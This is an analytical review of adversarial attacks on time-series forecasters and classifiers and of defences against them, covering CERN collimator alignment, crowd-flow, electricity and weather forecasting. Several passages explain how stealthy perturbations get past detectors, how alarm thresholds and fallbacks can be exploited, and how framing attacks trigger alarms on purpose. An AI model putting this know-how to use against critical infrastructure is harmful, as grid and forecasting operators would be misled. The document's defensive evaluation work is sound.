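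The system under test should include everything between the sensor and the forecast. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a test leaves out some of those steps. At CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, a neural network helps operators align a crystal that steers stray particles away from the beam. The network classifies windows of readings from two radiation sensors. Before it receives a window, software rescales each sensor's readings to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then pads the start with zeros to reach a fixed length.

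Rescaling readings to an average of zero limits which inputs can occur. For example, readings of 10, 12 and 14 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If an attack changes the middle number to 0.1, the average is no longer zero, so no sensor readings could have produced that input. Attack software that works directly on the network's input doesn't account for this limit.

Fink and colleagues ran standard attacks on 296 test windows, with and without the preprocessing. They recorded the share of windows on which each attack seemed to fail. Then they put the altered readings through the real pipeline, excluded changes that their model of sensor noise didn't allow, and counted again:

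| Attack | Software | Windows that seemed to resist | Windows that resisted in the real pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes all preprocessing | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Includes all preprocessing | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Ignores the added zeros | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Works directly on the network's input, with a simpler noise limit | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

The attack in the last row made the network look almost defenceless, because most of its altered inputs could not occur or did not work in practice. The error in the third row matters more to someone assessing a defence. Most of that attack's effort went into changes that the real pipeline discards, so it succeeded on only 8.1% of windows, compared with 16.2% for the ART attack that took account of all the preprocessing.

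Results differ even between the first two rows, where Foolbox and ART ran the same type of attack with the same settings but Foolbox succeeded on about 13 more windows. A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, so the share of windows where the attack fails is an upper limit on robustness. Using more than one implementation and more than one kind of attack makes that limit more reliable.

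This network classifies windows rather than forecasting, but forecasters' inputs are preprocessed too. CaV-detect's forecasters receive counts that the software has scaled and capped, and a weather model receives a grid that a weather centre has built from screened reports. A test should begin with the sensor readings if the attacker can alter only those, or with the finished window if the attacker can rewrite it. In both cases, the test should include the check.

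An evaluation also needs to cover sequences of forecasts. CaV-detect's consistency test checks whether each reading keeps its value as the window moves forward, and Fink and colleagues require their false readings to do so. In a trial on one recording, they found a single perturbation that met this requirement and changed the network's output over successive windows. An evaluation that attacks each window separately gives the attacker more freedom than a compromised sensor allows, and it produces mismatches that the consistency test can easily catch. It may therefore overstate both the damage and the detection rate.

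Several simple comparisons can expose a weak attack. An attacker who knows the check should do at least as well as one who doesn't, but the penalty attack on CaV-detect and the attack on 40% of time steps in the ILID tests both do worse. The FAR shouldn't fall when the budget grows, but it does for FGSM. With no limit on the changes, the attack should always succeed.

A low false rejection rate (FRR) or a conformal guarantee doesn't show that a check withstands an attacker who knows it, because both describe results on clean data and the attacker chooses the altered data. The evaluation should report the false acceptance rate (FAR) at a stated FRR, along with the number of attacked windows.

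Finally, someone other than the designers should try to break the check. Tramèr and colleagues examined defences from thirteen groups, all of which had released their code or supplied it on request. Twelve groups accepted that the new attacks worked, and the other never replied. Ma and colleagues don't release their attack code, because energy forecasting is connected to critical infrastructure. An independent test could still go ahead, since it requires the check, its thresholds and the data, but not the original attacks.

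## If a check can be passed, does it still limit the damage?

The false acceptance rate (FAR) measures how often attacks pass a check, but not how much harm they do afterwards. If every adaptive attack passes but none can move a demand forecast by more than 1%, an operator could tolerate that. A check that catches 95% of attacks might be worse if the other 5% can double the forecast. Judging a check therefore also requires measuring the largest error an attacker can cause without triggering it.

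*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposed judging attack detectors by plotting the worst damage from an undetected attack against the average time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less damage at the same false alarm rate. The paper also reviewed earlier detectors and found that many did not limit the damage from stealthy attacks.

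### The worst case for a linear forecast

The damage is easiest to calculate for a forecast that is a weighted sum of the readings, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If an attacker adds a change d to the readings, the forecast shifts by w·d. Suppose the overall length of d can't exceed ε. The shift is largest when d points in the same direction as w, which gives

largest shift without a check = ε × length of w

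Now add a check that requires the readings to satisfy certain linear equations. Clean readings satisfy them already, so the attacker can use only changes that leave every equation true. Split w into two perpendicular parts, one that lies among these permitted changes and one at right angles to all of them. The part at right angles contributes nothing to w·d, so

largest shift that passes = ε × length of the free part of w

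In the three-meter power network, two flows must add up to the reading of a sum meter. If the forecast follows the total, w is (0, 0, 1), with length 1. The free part is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), with length √(1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9), or about 0.82. The check flags any change to the sum meter alone, but it lowers the worst case by only 18%. The attacker can use part of the budget to change the other two meters so that they still add up to the sum meter's reading.

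Even that reduction disappears if the budget caps each reading separately, as in most published attacks. An attacker who can change each meter by up to 1 MW can add 0.5, 0.5 and 1 MW. The readings still add up, and the forecast shifts by the full 1 MW. With no size limit, the attacker can shift the forecast by any amount unless the free part of w is zero.

A check can cut much more when many meters measure the same thing. The table assumes 100 meters on one flow and a check that they all agree:

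| Forecast | Limit on the attacker | Worst shift without the check | Worst shift with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one meter | Overall length 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Follows one meter | Each reading changes by at most 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows one meter | As above, and one other meter is out of reach | 1 | 0 |
| Averages all 100 | Overall length 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A single meter that the attacker can't reach therefore matters more than the number of equations. Similarly, in the Melbourne pedestrian study, the conservation law limited the damage much less when the attacker controlled more of the counters. The last row shows that a check adds nothing if the forecast already makes good use of the redundancy.

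CaV-detect's consistency test can also reduce the damage by forcing the attacker to use the same false value in several forecasts. Suppose a forecaster extends the latest trend by doubling the latest count and subtracting the previous one. If each count can be changed by at most 10 devices, an attacker who can rewrite every window can add 10 to the latest count and subtract 10 from the previous one, making every forecast 30 too high. Under the consistency test, the latest count must keep its false value when it becomes the previous count half an hour later, so forecasts can be at most 10 too high on average. The attacker can still make every forecast wrong by 30, but only if the errors alternate between too high and too low.

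CaV-detect's validity rules are weaker because they are inequalities. If an input satisfies every rule with some slack, any small enough change passes, so the worst case for a small perturbation budget is the same as with no check.

Tolerances weaken an equation check in a similar way. If the alarm threshold on the residual is 1 MW, an attacker can add up to 1.73 MW to the sum meter alone without triggering the alarm. When the attack is limited to 10 MW in overall length, the worst shift is 8.7 MW, compared with 8.2 MW if the equation must hold exactly and 10 MW without a check.

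For a neural network, w is the gradient at a given input window, so these results hold only for small changes. They still show why the predictor matters as much as the check. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models*, an attack worsened the accuracy of two deep traffic forecasters by up to 54%. The same kind of attack affected linear regression and a historical average by less than 3% or not at all, although neither was very accurate before the attack.

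### What the alarm threshold allows over time

A higher detection threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets an attacker do more damage undetected. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes varying the threshold at random, so that it is high enough to limit false alarms in some periods and low enough to limit damage in others.

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes zero-alarm attacks, which never set off the detector, from hidden attacks, which set it off as often as clean data does. If a half-hourly check normally raises 88 false alarms a year, a hidden attacker who can avoid alarms in all the other windows could make changes of any size in 88 windows a year. This works only if the operator has stopped investigating individual alarms.

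An attacker may also gain more from a brief, obvious attack than from a long, stealthy one. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) measured how many vehicles failed to get through an intersection before a detector flagged tampering with the signals. Larger attacks set off the detector sooner but held up more vehicles in total. In this example, the detector made stealth pointless, but blatant attacks did the most damage before the alarm.

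### Moving real devices around Beijing

Ali and colleagues also tested their physical attacker, who can raise counts only by bringing real devices into districts. This attacker can read the forecaster's weights and inputs, may query it 20 times and controls between 500 and 15,000 devices.

Ali and colleagues conclude that such an attack needs an impractically large number of devices, particularly when CaV-detect is running, and they kept this claim in the 2024 journal version. But they show the results only as curves and never state how many devices would produce a given error.

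The paper's interpretation of the curves is also doubtful. The curves show the squared distance between the forecast and the attacker's target, so a smaller value should mean a more successful attack. The paper interprets them this way for attackers inside the pipeline. The physical attacker's values were even smaller, yet the paper takes this as a sign that the physical attack is harder. Unless the two experiments differed in some other way, the smaller values suggest that it is easier.

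A physical attacker would need roughly 10,240 devices to raise the inflow of all 1,024 cells by 10 each, the smallest budget per count for an attacker inside the pipeline. This assumes that each device crosses into a new cell every half hour. Each crossing also adds a departure from a neighbouring cell, which helps to satisfy the validity rules. The largest device budget is enough for this, but a physical attacker would do less damage than one inside the pipeline because they can't lower any counts. Matching the largest pipeline budget, 100 devices per count, would take 102,400 devices.

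An attack on one district and its 24 neighbours would take only 250 devices at 10 per cell, or 2,500 at 100 per cell. Ali and colleagues aimed for a target across the whole city, so their experiment doesn't show how many devices a local attack needs. Ten thousand taxis would be impractical, but if the operator counts phones running an app, an attacker might be able to fake them in software at little cost.

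The experiment offers some indirect evidence that CaV-detect limits damage. With the smaller device budgets, PGD was more effective than CVPR, the attack with CaV-detect's rules built in. Ali and colleagues explain that PGD broke the validity rules more often, while CVPR had to match its false arrivals with departures. Obeying the rules therefore seems to make an attack less effective when devices are scarce.

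The forecasters also limited what an attacker could achieve. In a separate test without CaV-detect, Ali and colleagues let the attacker use any inputs to try to make the models forecast two chosen crowd patterns. None of the three forecasters produced either pattern exactly, and the MLP gave similar forecasts for both. Ali and colleagues attribute this to training data in which most crowd patterns look alike. A forecast can still do harm without matching a chosen pattern.

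### Forecasting as a game against a hidden attacker

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) allow the attacker to change the readings by any amount, provided the check raises alarms no more often than it does on clean data. This permitted alarm rate is the attacker's detection budget.

The defender moves first and chooses a forecaster. The attacker knows the forecaster, the check and its threshold, and responds with the undetected attack that causes the largest average squared error. The defender wants the forecaster for which that worst case is smallest:

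minimum over forecasters f of [ maximum over undetected attacks a of the average of |f(y + a) − true future values|² ]

Here y is the clean input. Anand and Pappas argue that this constraint is more realistic than a size limit, because real attackers worry about detection. It also allows stronger attacks. In some forecasters, a carefully shaped input can make internal values grow very large while the signal that the check monitors stays small. *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (2025) studies the related question of when false readings in control systems can grow without limit and stay hidden.

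The forecaster in the game is Spacetime, a state-space model, which carries a summary of the past forward and updates it at each step. Anand and Pappas derive error bounds for a simplified version without the nonlinear parts. Its forecast of h future values from ℓ readings is Hu, where u is the input window and H is a matrix of weights. For an attack of overall length 1, the largest possible change in the forecast is the largest singular value of H, which plays the same role as the length of w. They bound it by

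‖H‖₁ / √h ≤ largest change ≤ √ℓ × ‖H‖₁

where ‖H‖₁ is the greatest total effect, ignoring signs, that a one-unit change in any single reading has on the forecast. With 84 readings and 12 forecast hours, as in their experiments, the upper bound is 32 times the lower one.

The formula for H is more useful for showing which forecasters are vulnerable. If the model multiplies its internal summary by 1.05 at each step, a change in the first reading grows about 60-fold over 84 steps. Anand and Pappas therefore recommend keeping such factors below 1, especially for long windows and long forecasts. In a small experiment, the error grew with both lengths. But in the test of longer windows, the factor in the part of the model that reads the input was already below 1 (between 0.87 and 0.93), so the test doesn't confirm exponential growth from that part.

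These bounds assume an attack of fixed size and don't account for the check, so they don't limit the damage in the game itself. To limit that damage, Anand and Pappas rely on adversarial training. They train Spacetime on clean data, compute attacks that stop at the check's threshold, and then continue training the model on the attacked inputs paired with the correct answers.

They tried this on one customer's hourly electricity use, with two checks. One is an autoencoder, a type of reconstruction detector. The other measures the gap between the forecast and the values it was meant to predict. For comparison, they also trained a version against attacks with an ordinary size limit:

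| What limited the attacker | Length of the attack | Average error under attack | Error per unit of attack | Added error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 634 | 225 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Forecast-error check | 236 | 108 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Size limit | 397 | 154 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Anand and Pappas favour the autoencoder because it has the lowest error per unit of attack. But the operator has to deal with the total error, which was more than twice as large with the autoencoder as with the forecast-error check. The autoencoder also raised four or five false alarms a month, while the forecast-error check raised two or three a year. By the standard of Urbina and colleagues, the forecast-error check did better on both error and false alarms.

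The autoencoder has an advantage per unit because the model has an average error of about 46 even without an attack, and a larger attack spreads that error over more units. Subtracting this error, as in the last column, reverses the order.

The forecast-error check limits damage almost by definition. Its threshold is 400, so a 12-hour forecast triggers an alarm if its average error exceeds 400/√12, or about 115. The attacks reached 108. But the operator can't compute this error until the 12 hours have passed.

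Anand and Pappas also describe an attacker who has no access to the forecaster, either to query it or to compute gradients. This attacker assumes that the forecast grows in proportion to the input, and rescales the whole window so that the error should stay just under the threshold. The attacker must know the threshold, the input and the true future values, though a real attacker could only estimate the future values.

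On three datasets from the Monash forecasting archive, the attacker without access to the forecaster did more damage than one who used its gradients. The average error was 0.261 compared with 0.069 on San Francisco traffic, 922 compared with 380 on US births, and 12.4 compared with 8.9 on river flow. An attacker who knows the forecaster could have used the same rescaling, so the gradient attack must have been far from the worst case. The river-flow figures are also odd because the threshold of 10 should keep the average error below 2.9, but the forecaster's error was 10.6 even on clean data.

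That weakness matters because Anand and Pappas used the same gradient method to measure the benefit of adversarial training on these datasets, this time with the autoencoder as the check:

| Dataset | Error under attack, before and after training | Error added by the attack, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.069 → 0.065 | 0.057 → 0.053 |
| River flow | 12.06 → 10.10 | 1.44 → 2.75 |
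| US births | 380.3 → 367.2 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

Extra training lowered the error under attack by 3 to 16%. The largest improvement was on river flow. It came entirely from better forecasts on clean data, since the error added by the attack nearly doubled. The attack barely affected forecasts of US births, with or without the extra training.

### Making the predictor harder to move

Hardening changes how the predictor responds to a false reading, regardless of which check is used. Adversarial training can reduce w directly. Randomized smoothing averages the forecasts from noisy copies of the input. It has no effect on a linear forecaster, because the noise cancels out in the average. It helps when a network reacts sharply to one small change and mildly to others nearby, because averaging reduces the sharp reaction.

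An operator can add smoothing to a finished predictor without retraining it. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) found that this usually helped against moderate and large attacks but could make forecasts slightly worse under small ones. It also found, unexpectedly, that adding noise to the training data tended to improve ordinary forecasts.

Liu and colleagues, whose 2022 study attacked one series through changes to others, compared several defences on a network that forecasts ten series at once. In their adversarial training, an attack generator learns to do as much damage as possible while the forecaster learns to withstand it. The table gives the forecast loss, where lower is better:

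| Data | Altered series | No defence | Noisy training data | Noisy training data and smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | None | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic | Up to 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity | None | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| Electricity | About 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Electricity | Up to 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

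Adversarial training did best against the broadest attacks, and none of the three defences made forecasts worse on clean data. But all three did worse than no defence when the attacker altered about one electricity series. Adding smoothing to training on noisy data helped little, improving forecasts in only 12 of the 20 attacked settings on these two datasets.

Smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove that an attack of Euclidean length ‖δ‖ can change any cumulative probability in the forecast (the predicted chance that values stay below given levels) by at most √d × ‖δ‖ / σ, where d is the number of series and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the guarantee is useful only if ‖δ‖ is below σ/√d. With ten series and a σ of 10 units, that threshold is about 3.2 units for the whole window. An attack of that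 length that changes 240 readings equally changes each by about 0.2 units, a fiftieth of the noise's standard deviation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a general problem with guarantees, which are rigorous but often conservative.

Later results for smoothing are better but uneven. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested networks that predict where a vehicle will go from its recent path. Their attacker alters the vehicle's steering and acceleration, so a real vehicle could drive the false path. A check on vehicle physics would not catch this path, so the study is a fair test of what hardening can add after such a check.

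An attack that moved the path by up to 25 cm raised the average prediction error of a network called Trajectron++ from 0.12 to 4.99 metres on recordings from German roundabouts. Smoothing during both training and use cut this to 0.49 metres, but tripled the error on clean data to 0.38 metres. Smoothing with poorly chosen noise doubled the error under attack to 10.6 metres. On data from a driving simulator, the one setting that preserved the network's accuracy on clean data reduced the error under attack by only 1 to 4%.

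Some of these gains may also shrink against a better attack. With smoothing, another network, ADAPT, had an error of 1.51 metres when the attacker could move the path by up to 25 cm, but 1.43 metres when the attacker could move it by up to 1 metre. The error was smaller even though the attacker had more freedom, which suggests that the search missed stronger attacks on the smoothed network.

A check adds less to a hardened predictor when both block the same changes. In the three-meter network, adversarial training could replace the weights (0, 0, 1) with (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). Forecasts on clean data would stay the same because the two flows add up to the total, but the worst shift would fall from 1 to 0.82. The check alone gives the same reduction, so adding it would gain nothing against small attacks. It would still stop large attacks that make the readings inconsistent, such as a false 100 MW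 on the sum meter alone.

The gains multiply when the check limits the size of a change and training makes the predictor less sensitive to the changes that remain. If the check halves the largest possible change and training halves the predictor's sensitivity, the worst shift in the forecast falls to a quarter. Anand and Pappas train against attacks that already pass the check, which is a sensible way to aim for this. Their electricity results don't yet show a benefit, because the added error per unit of attack was about the same as after ordinary adversarial training.

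## What should happen to a flagged input, and does the forecasting service suffer?

A check in front of an unchanged predictor does not reduce accuracy on the windows it accepts, because the predictor gives the same forecast as before. For a flagged window, the operator has to go without a forecast, wait for a person to decide, repair the data or use a weaker forecast. If the flag is a false alarm, the service gets worse for no benefit.

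### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose the operator replaces the forecast for every flagged window with one from a fallback, such as a simpler model. The average error on clean data is then

average error = (1 − FRR) × predictor's error on accepted windows + FRR × fallback's error on flagged windows

If a half-hourly demand forecast is wrong by 2% on average, the fallback is wrong by 5%, and the false rejection rate (FRR) is 1%, the average error rises only from 2% to 2.03%, but the whole increase falls on about 175 forecasts a year. False alarms also tend to cluster in extreme weather, which Imgrund and colleagues call anomalous by definition, and a simple fallback is likely to do badly in those conditions.

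The check also prevents some errors. Suppose an attack makes a forecast wrong by 10%, and the check catches 80% of attacked windows. Each attack caught then reduces error by 5 percentage points, and each false alarm adds 3. With 10 attacked windows a year, the check removes 40 points of error in total but adds about 525, so it makes forecasts worse on average. The error removed would equal the error added at about 130 attacked windows a year. An operator may still want the check, because one error of 10% at peak demand can do more harm than many errors of 5%.

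If the fallback's error were 3% instead of 5%, the check would break even at about 31 attacked windows a year.

### Asking a person, or using older data

In Australia's main electricity market, a person has reviewed alarms for years. Software sets prices and power stations' output every five minutes. *Rule as made*, from AEMC, the commission that makes the market's rules, covers errors in the software's inputs, including measurements and five-minute demand forecasts. The check uses the software's results, flagging an interval when prices and the flow of power between regions change sharply.

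Under AEMO's *Automated Procedures for Identifying Intervals Subject to Review* (2019), the system announces that a flagged interval's prices are not firm, and staff have up to 30 minutes to reject them. Later intervals also come under review until staff decide or the 30 minutes run out. NEMMCO, which ran the market before AEMO, argued that a person should decide because automatic checks struggle to tell wrong results from unusual but correct ones. It said control-room staff could normally do this reliably and quickly.

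The check flagged 376 intervals in 2020, and none contained a wrong input, according to AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Dispatch Intervals Subject to Review* (2021). That is an FRR of about 0.36%, or roughly one false alarm a day. Many of these false alarms occurred because power stations changed their bids. Staff accepted all 376 prices, which supports NEMMCO's view that people can recognise false alarms. It doesn't show that they would recognise an attack, because none of the inputs they reviewed were wrong.

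The rules once required that most flagged intervals either contain a wrong input or directly follow an interval that did. AEMC's *Final Rule Determination* (2009) removed that requirement.

The check did catch a real error in June 2021. AEMO's *Incorrect SCADA Values at Dederang Terminal Station* (2021) reports that the check flagged ten consecutive intervals, the first four of which had used incorrect sensor values. AEMO replaced the prices for those four with the prices from the last correct interval. This corrected what people paid, but the software had already used the incorrect values to decide which power stations should run. A forecaster has the same problem if people act on a forecast before anyone reviews the alarm.

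Under AEMO's draft *WEM Procedure Identification of Affected Dispatch Intervals* (2023) for Western Australia, AEMO responds to bad data before running the software by looking for the same information from another source. If it can't find any, it does not run the software for that interval. This avoids acting on false data but leaves the interval without a result.

### Six detectors and a coordinator

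Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, try to avoid such gaps in energy forecasting by repairing flagged windows. Five of them also worked on ILID, the check that compares forecasts from parts of a window. Their new system uses six specialist detectors, each of which estimates how likely it is that someone has attacked the window:

- The first looks at the time, including the hour, weekday and season.
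- The second looks at 31 statistics of the forecast, such as its average, range and roughness.
- The third looks at the same statistics for a test forecast. The system hides the later part of the window, and the predictor forecasts it from the earlier part.
- The fourth compares this test forecast with the hidden readings, using 16 measures of error and similarity.
- The fifth makes the same comparison with 12 measures based mainly on entropy, which describes how irregular a series is.
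- The sixth scores the window with a small extra layer, called a projection head, attached to the predictor.

If the sixth detector's score is 0.5 or higher, the system smooths the window and scores it again. If it still looks suspicious, the system splits it into odd- and even-numbered readings, much as ILID does, and scores each half.

The coordinator, a small neural network, accepts or rejects the window based on the six estimates and the number of extra steps that the sixth detector needed. Shi and colleagues train the detectors and the coordinator together by reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for avoiding forecast errors and penalizes it for missed attacks, false alarms and extra computing time. The predictor's weights stay fixed.

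The evaluation used hourly electricity data from US regions, Romania and individual customers. The attacks were DGA, which is the black-box attack from the ILID tests, and GenIAS, which generates realistic anomalies. With TimeLLM as the predictor and the better of two training methods, the F1 score was above 0.91 for every combination of dataset and attack. Other configurations did worse, and some scored only 0.78 against DGA.

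For comparison, Shi and colleagues used the anomaly detector that comes with TimeGPT, whose F1 never exceeded 0.32. That is a weak baseline. Half the test windows in the customer data were attacked, so flagging every window would have given an F1 of 0.67.

The scores may not be F1. The Romanian test had 450 windows, and all ten scores published for it are whole multiples of 1/450. The share of windows classified correctly would always be such a multiple, but F1 usually would not.

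A more useful comparison gives the same kinds of evidence to different coordinators:

| Coordinator | FRR | Share of attacks missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10.8% | 13.9% | 0.875 |
| Logistic regression | 6.2% | 8.4% | 0.920 |
| Neural network with ordinary training | 3.4% | 5.2% | 0.951 |
| Reinforcement learning, better method | 2.2% | 3.8% | 0.965 |

Reinforcement learning helped, but an ordinary neural network did almost as well. A false rejection rate (FRR) of 2.2% would still mean about 190 false alarms a year for each series forecast hourly.

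The system's performance on unfamiliar attacks is unknown, because Shi and colleagues trained it on labelled examples of DGA and GenIAS and tested it on new windows altered by the same two attacks. They assume the attacker knows how the defence works but not its exact settings, yet neither attack was designed to get past it.

The system is only partly model-agnostic. An operator could run the first five detectors on any predictor that accepts queries, but the sixth may need more access because its projection head is attached to the predictor. Shi and colleagues also train the system separately for each predictor, and its results vary between them. With the same training method and DGA attacks on the Romanian data, the score was 0.99 with TimeLLM and 0.78 with TimesFM. They did not test the system on TimeGPT, whose weights are private.

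### Repairing the window

Rejected windows go to a repair step based on wavelets, which separate a series into a smooth part and several levels of detail. In the simplest version, readings of 100 and 110 MW become an average of 105 and a difference of 10. Shrinking the difference to 6 and rebuilding the pair gives 102 and 108. This removes some of the jaggedness that an attack may add. But if the attack raises both readings by 20 MW, only the average changes, so shrinking the difference doesn't correct it.

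Shi and colleagues use four levels of detail. For each rejected window, the system searches up to 10,000 clean windows from the same customer's history for the most similar one. It then chooses how much to shrink each level to bring the repaired window as close as possible to that clean window. It doesn't replace the rejected window with the clean one, because that would erase real changes in demand.

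If even the most similar clean window is too different, the system skips the repair and uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent conditions will continue. Shi and colleagues don't report how accurate this fallback was.

The repair reduced the input error by 35 to 83%. This error is the sum of squared changes from the clean window, divided by the clean window's squared variation around its average. Replacing the whole window with a flat line at its true average would give an error of 1. On the US data, repair cut the error from 11.5 to 1.9 under GenIAS, the 83% reduction, and from 2.4 to 1.6 under DGA. Both repaired inputs were still further from the clean data than the flat line, although a few unusually steady windows could have inflated the averages.

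These attacks were also large. An error of 2.4 means the typical change was about 1.6 times the window's standard deviation, whereas the ILID tests allowed about a fifth of a standard deviation. The results therefore don't show how the system would handle small perturbations.

For the operator, the forecast matters more than the input. The table shows how far the forecasts were from those made with clean data, on the same scale:

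| Data and attack | TimeLLM, before and after repair | TimesFM, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| US regions, DGA | 0.83 → 0.42 | 0.66 → 0.59 |
| US regions, GenIAS | 10.42 → 1.14 | 1.28 → 1.00 |
| Romania, DGA | 1.19 → 0.72 | 0.52 → 0.47 |
| Romania, GenIAS | 5.42 → 0.63 | 1.11 → 0.96 |

Repair always helped, but it never came close to restoring the clean forecast. It helped TimesFM much less than TimeLLM, partly because the attacks had damaged TimesFM's forecasts less. The percentage reductions for individual customers mean little, because some of the errors were in the hundreds of thousands. These errors probably arose because the calculation divides by the variation in each window, which is tiny when the window is almost flat.

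Repair can also do harm, especially when the rejected window was clean. Shi and colleagues count a repair as harmful if it raises the forecast error by more than 1%:

| Conditions | Rejected windows repaired | Reduction in input error | Harmful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same season as the stored history | 94.2% | 61.8% | 2.1% |
| Different season | 72.6% | 42.8% | 8.4% |
| Rare events | 55.1% | 29.4% | 9.7% |

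Repair did worst during rare events, when false alarms are also likely to be most common. During these events, the system used the persistence forecast for 45% of rejected windows. Removing the rule that skips doubtful repairs raised the rate of harmful repairs in ordinary conditions from 2.1% to 5.4%. A standard smoothing filter did harm in 12.7% of cases.

### How much time a check can take

On a workstation with a powerful graphics card, detection and repair took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst. Shi and colleagues compare these times with a 16-millisecond limit from a standard for sending control messages within electricity substations. The limit includes transmission, so the slowest case would leave only 1.5 milliseconds to deliver the message. A slower computer could easily exceed the limit.

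The limit hardly matters for the forecasts in the experiments, because the readings were hourly and a delay of a few seconds would rarely affect a forecast for the next hour. Waiting for a person to review the input would matter more, since a 30-minute review would use up half the time before the next reading.

Shi and colleagues propose using an AI agent, Claude Code, to help people investigate attacks. The agent searches logs from grid equipment and must support each warning with matching log entries. In a simulated grid, it found 14 of 18 attacks and raised 5 false alarms in 30 days, while a set of fixed rules found 11 and raised 8. The agent found only two of the four attacks that falsified measurements to mislead the control centre, which are the most relevant to a forecaster's inputs.

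### Comparing an AI forecast with a physics-based one

A weather centre can compare an AI forecast with one from a physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues consider doing this whenever the AI model predicts extreme weather, but conclude that it isn't an adequate defence.

Their first objection is that an attacker may want to hide a storm or heatwave. In one test, they altered the inputs for the 2006 European heatwave, and GenCast then forecast 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. Since the forecast showed no extreme heat, it would not have triggered a comparison with a physics-based model. This is a good argument against comparing only extreme forecasts. A routine comparison would probably have revealed the difference, provided the physics-based model still predicted the heatwave.

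That seems likely for an attack designed for GenCast. Mahendran and colleagues argue that designing perturbations for physics-based models would take too much time and money. But GenCast and physics-based models depend on many of the same observations, so a large false reading could distort both forecasts.

The second objection is that disagreement doesn't prove tampering, because AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) adds that which model is better can depend on the weather variable, region and period. So an operator would need to know how much the two forecasts normally disagree in each situation.

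Suppose two temperature forecasts each have errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the errors are independent, the difference between the forecasts has a standard deviation of 2.8 °C, and a threshold of three standard deviations is 8.5 °C. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because both models start from similar data, the threshold falls to 3.8 °C. So shared data can make the comparison more sensitive to an attack that affects only the AI model.

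To be useful, a check must flag attacked forecasts more often than clean ones, but it doesn't have to prove tampering. Imgrund and colleagues did not measure either rate for this comparison. If a centre ran the physics-based model every time and waited for both forecasts, it would lose the speed of the AI forecast. The check would add little work for a centre that already runs both models.

A weather forecasting service would also have an unusually good fallback in the physics-based forecast. Mahendran and colleagues describe the newest AI models as equal to or better than the leading physics-based model on most variables. Even where the AI model is better, using the physics-based forecast after a false alarm may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly. It also avoids a gap in the forecasts, and they say even temporary interruptions are a large problem for ECMWF.

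### Attackers who want an alarm

An attacker may set off a check on purpose, as in the power-grid attack that makes the operator's software discard a correct reading. *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2013) studies such attacks on a common procedure that removes the worst-fitting meter, recalculates the state of the grid and repeats until the readings agree.

Under certain conditions, an attacker can distort the estimated state this way by any amount while controlling only half as many meters as a hidden attack would need. Kim and colleagues confirmed that the attack worked on two standard test grids, with 14 and 118 junctions. The automatic response therefore made the grid easier to attack than one would expect from the residual test alone.

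Forecasting systems that replace a rejected window face a related risk. In the example at the start of this section, anyone who can set off the alarm at will can raise the forecast error from 2% to 5% without getting past the check. The attacker can also choose when to do this. Suppose demand is 1,000 MW in the late afternoon and will reach 1,200 MW two hours later. A persistence forecast, which repeats the latest value, would be about 17% too low. A forecast based on the same hour a week earlier would probably be closer, and an attacker who can only falsify new readings could not change it.

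Strict checks are the easiest to trigger. One altered count can make CaV-detect reject a window and the next five. An attacker inside the pipeline could therefore keep the service on its fallback all day by changing one number every three hours. Deleting rejected windows from memory would prevent the five extra alarms.

Attackers might also exploit the time a check takes. Mahendran and colleagues describe attacks that make a neural network run as slowly as possible. Shi and colleagues' system does more work on suspicious windows, so an attacker could try to send many windows down its slowest path.

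Repeated false alarms can lead operators to loosen a check. After the 376 false alarms of 2020, AEMO proposed raising the threshold for changes in flow on one link between regions from 150 to 300 MW. It had good reasons, including an increase in the link's capacity. But if an attacker had caused the alarms, the higher threshold would have made a later attack easier to hide.

An attacker who sets off alarms also risks discovery if someone investigates. When other sensors measure the same thing, the operator can reduce the incentive to set off alarms by replacing only the suspicious readings. But Kim and colleagues' attack shows that the operator has to be careful about which readings to replace.
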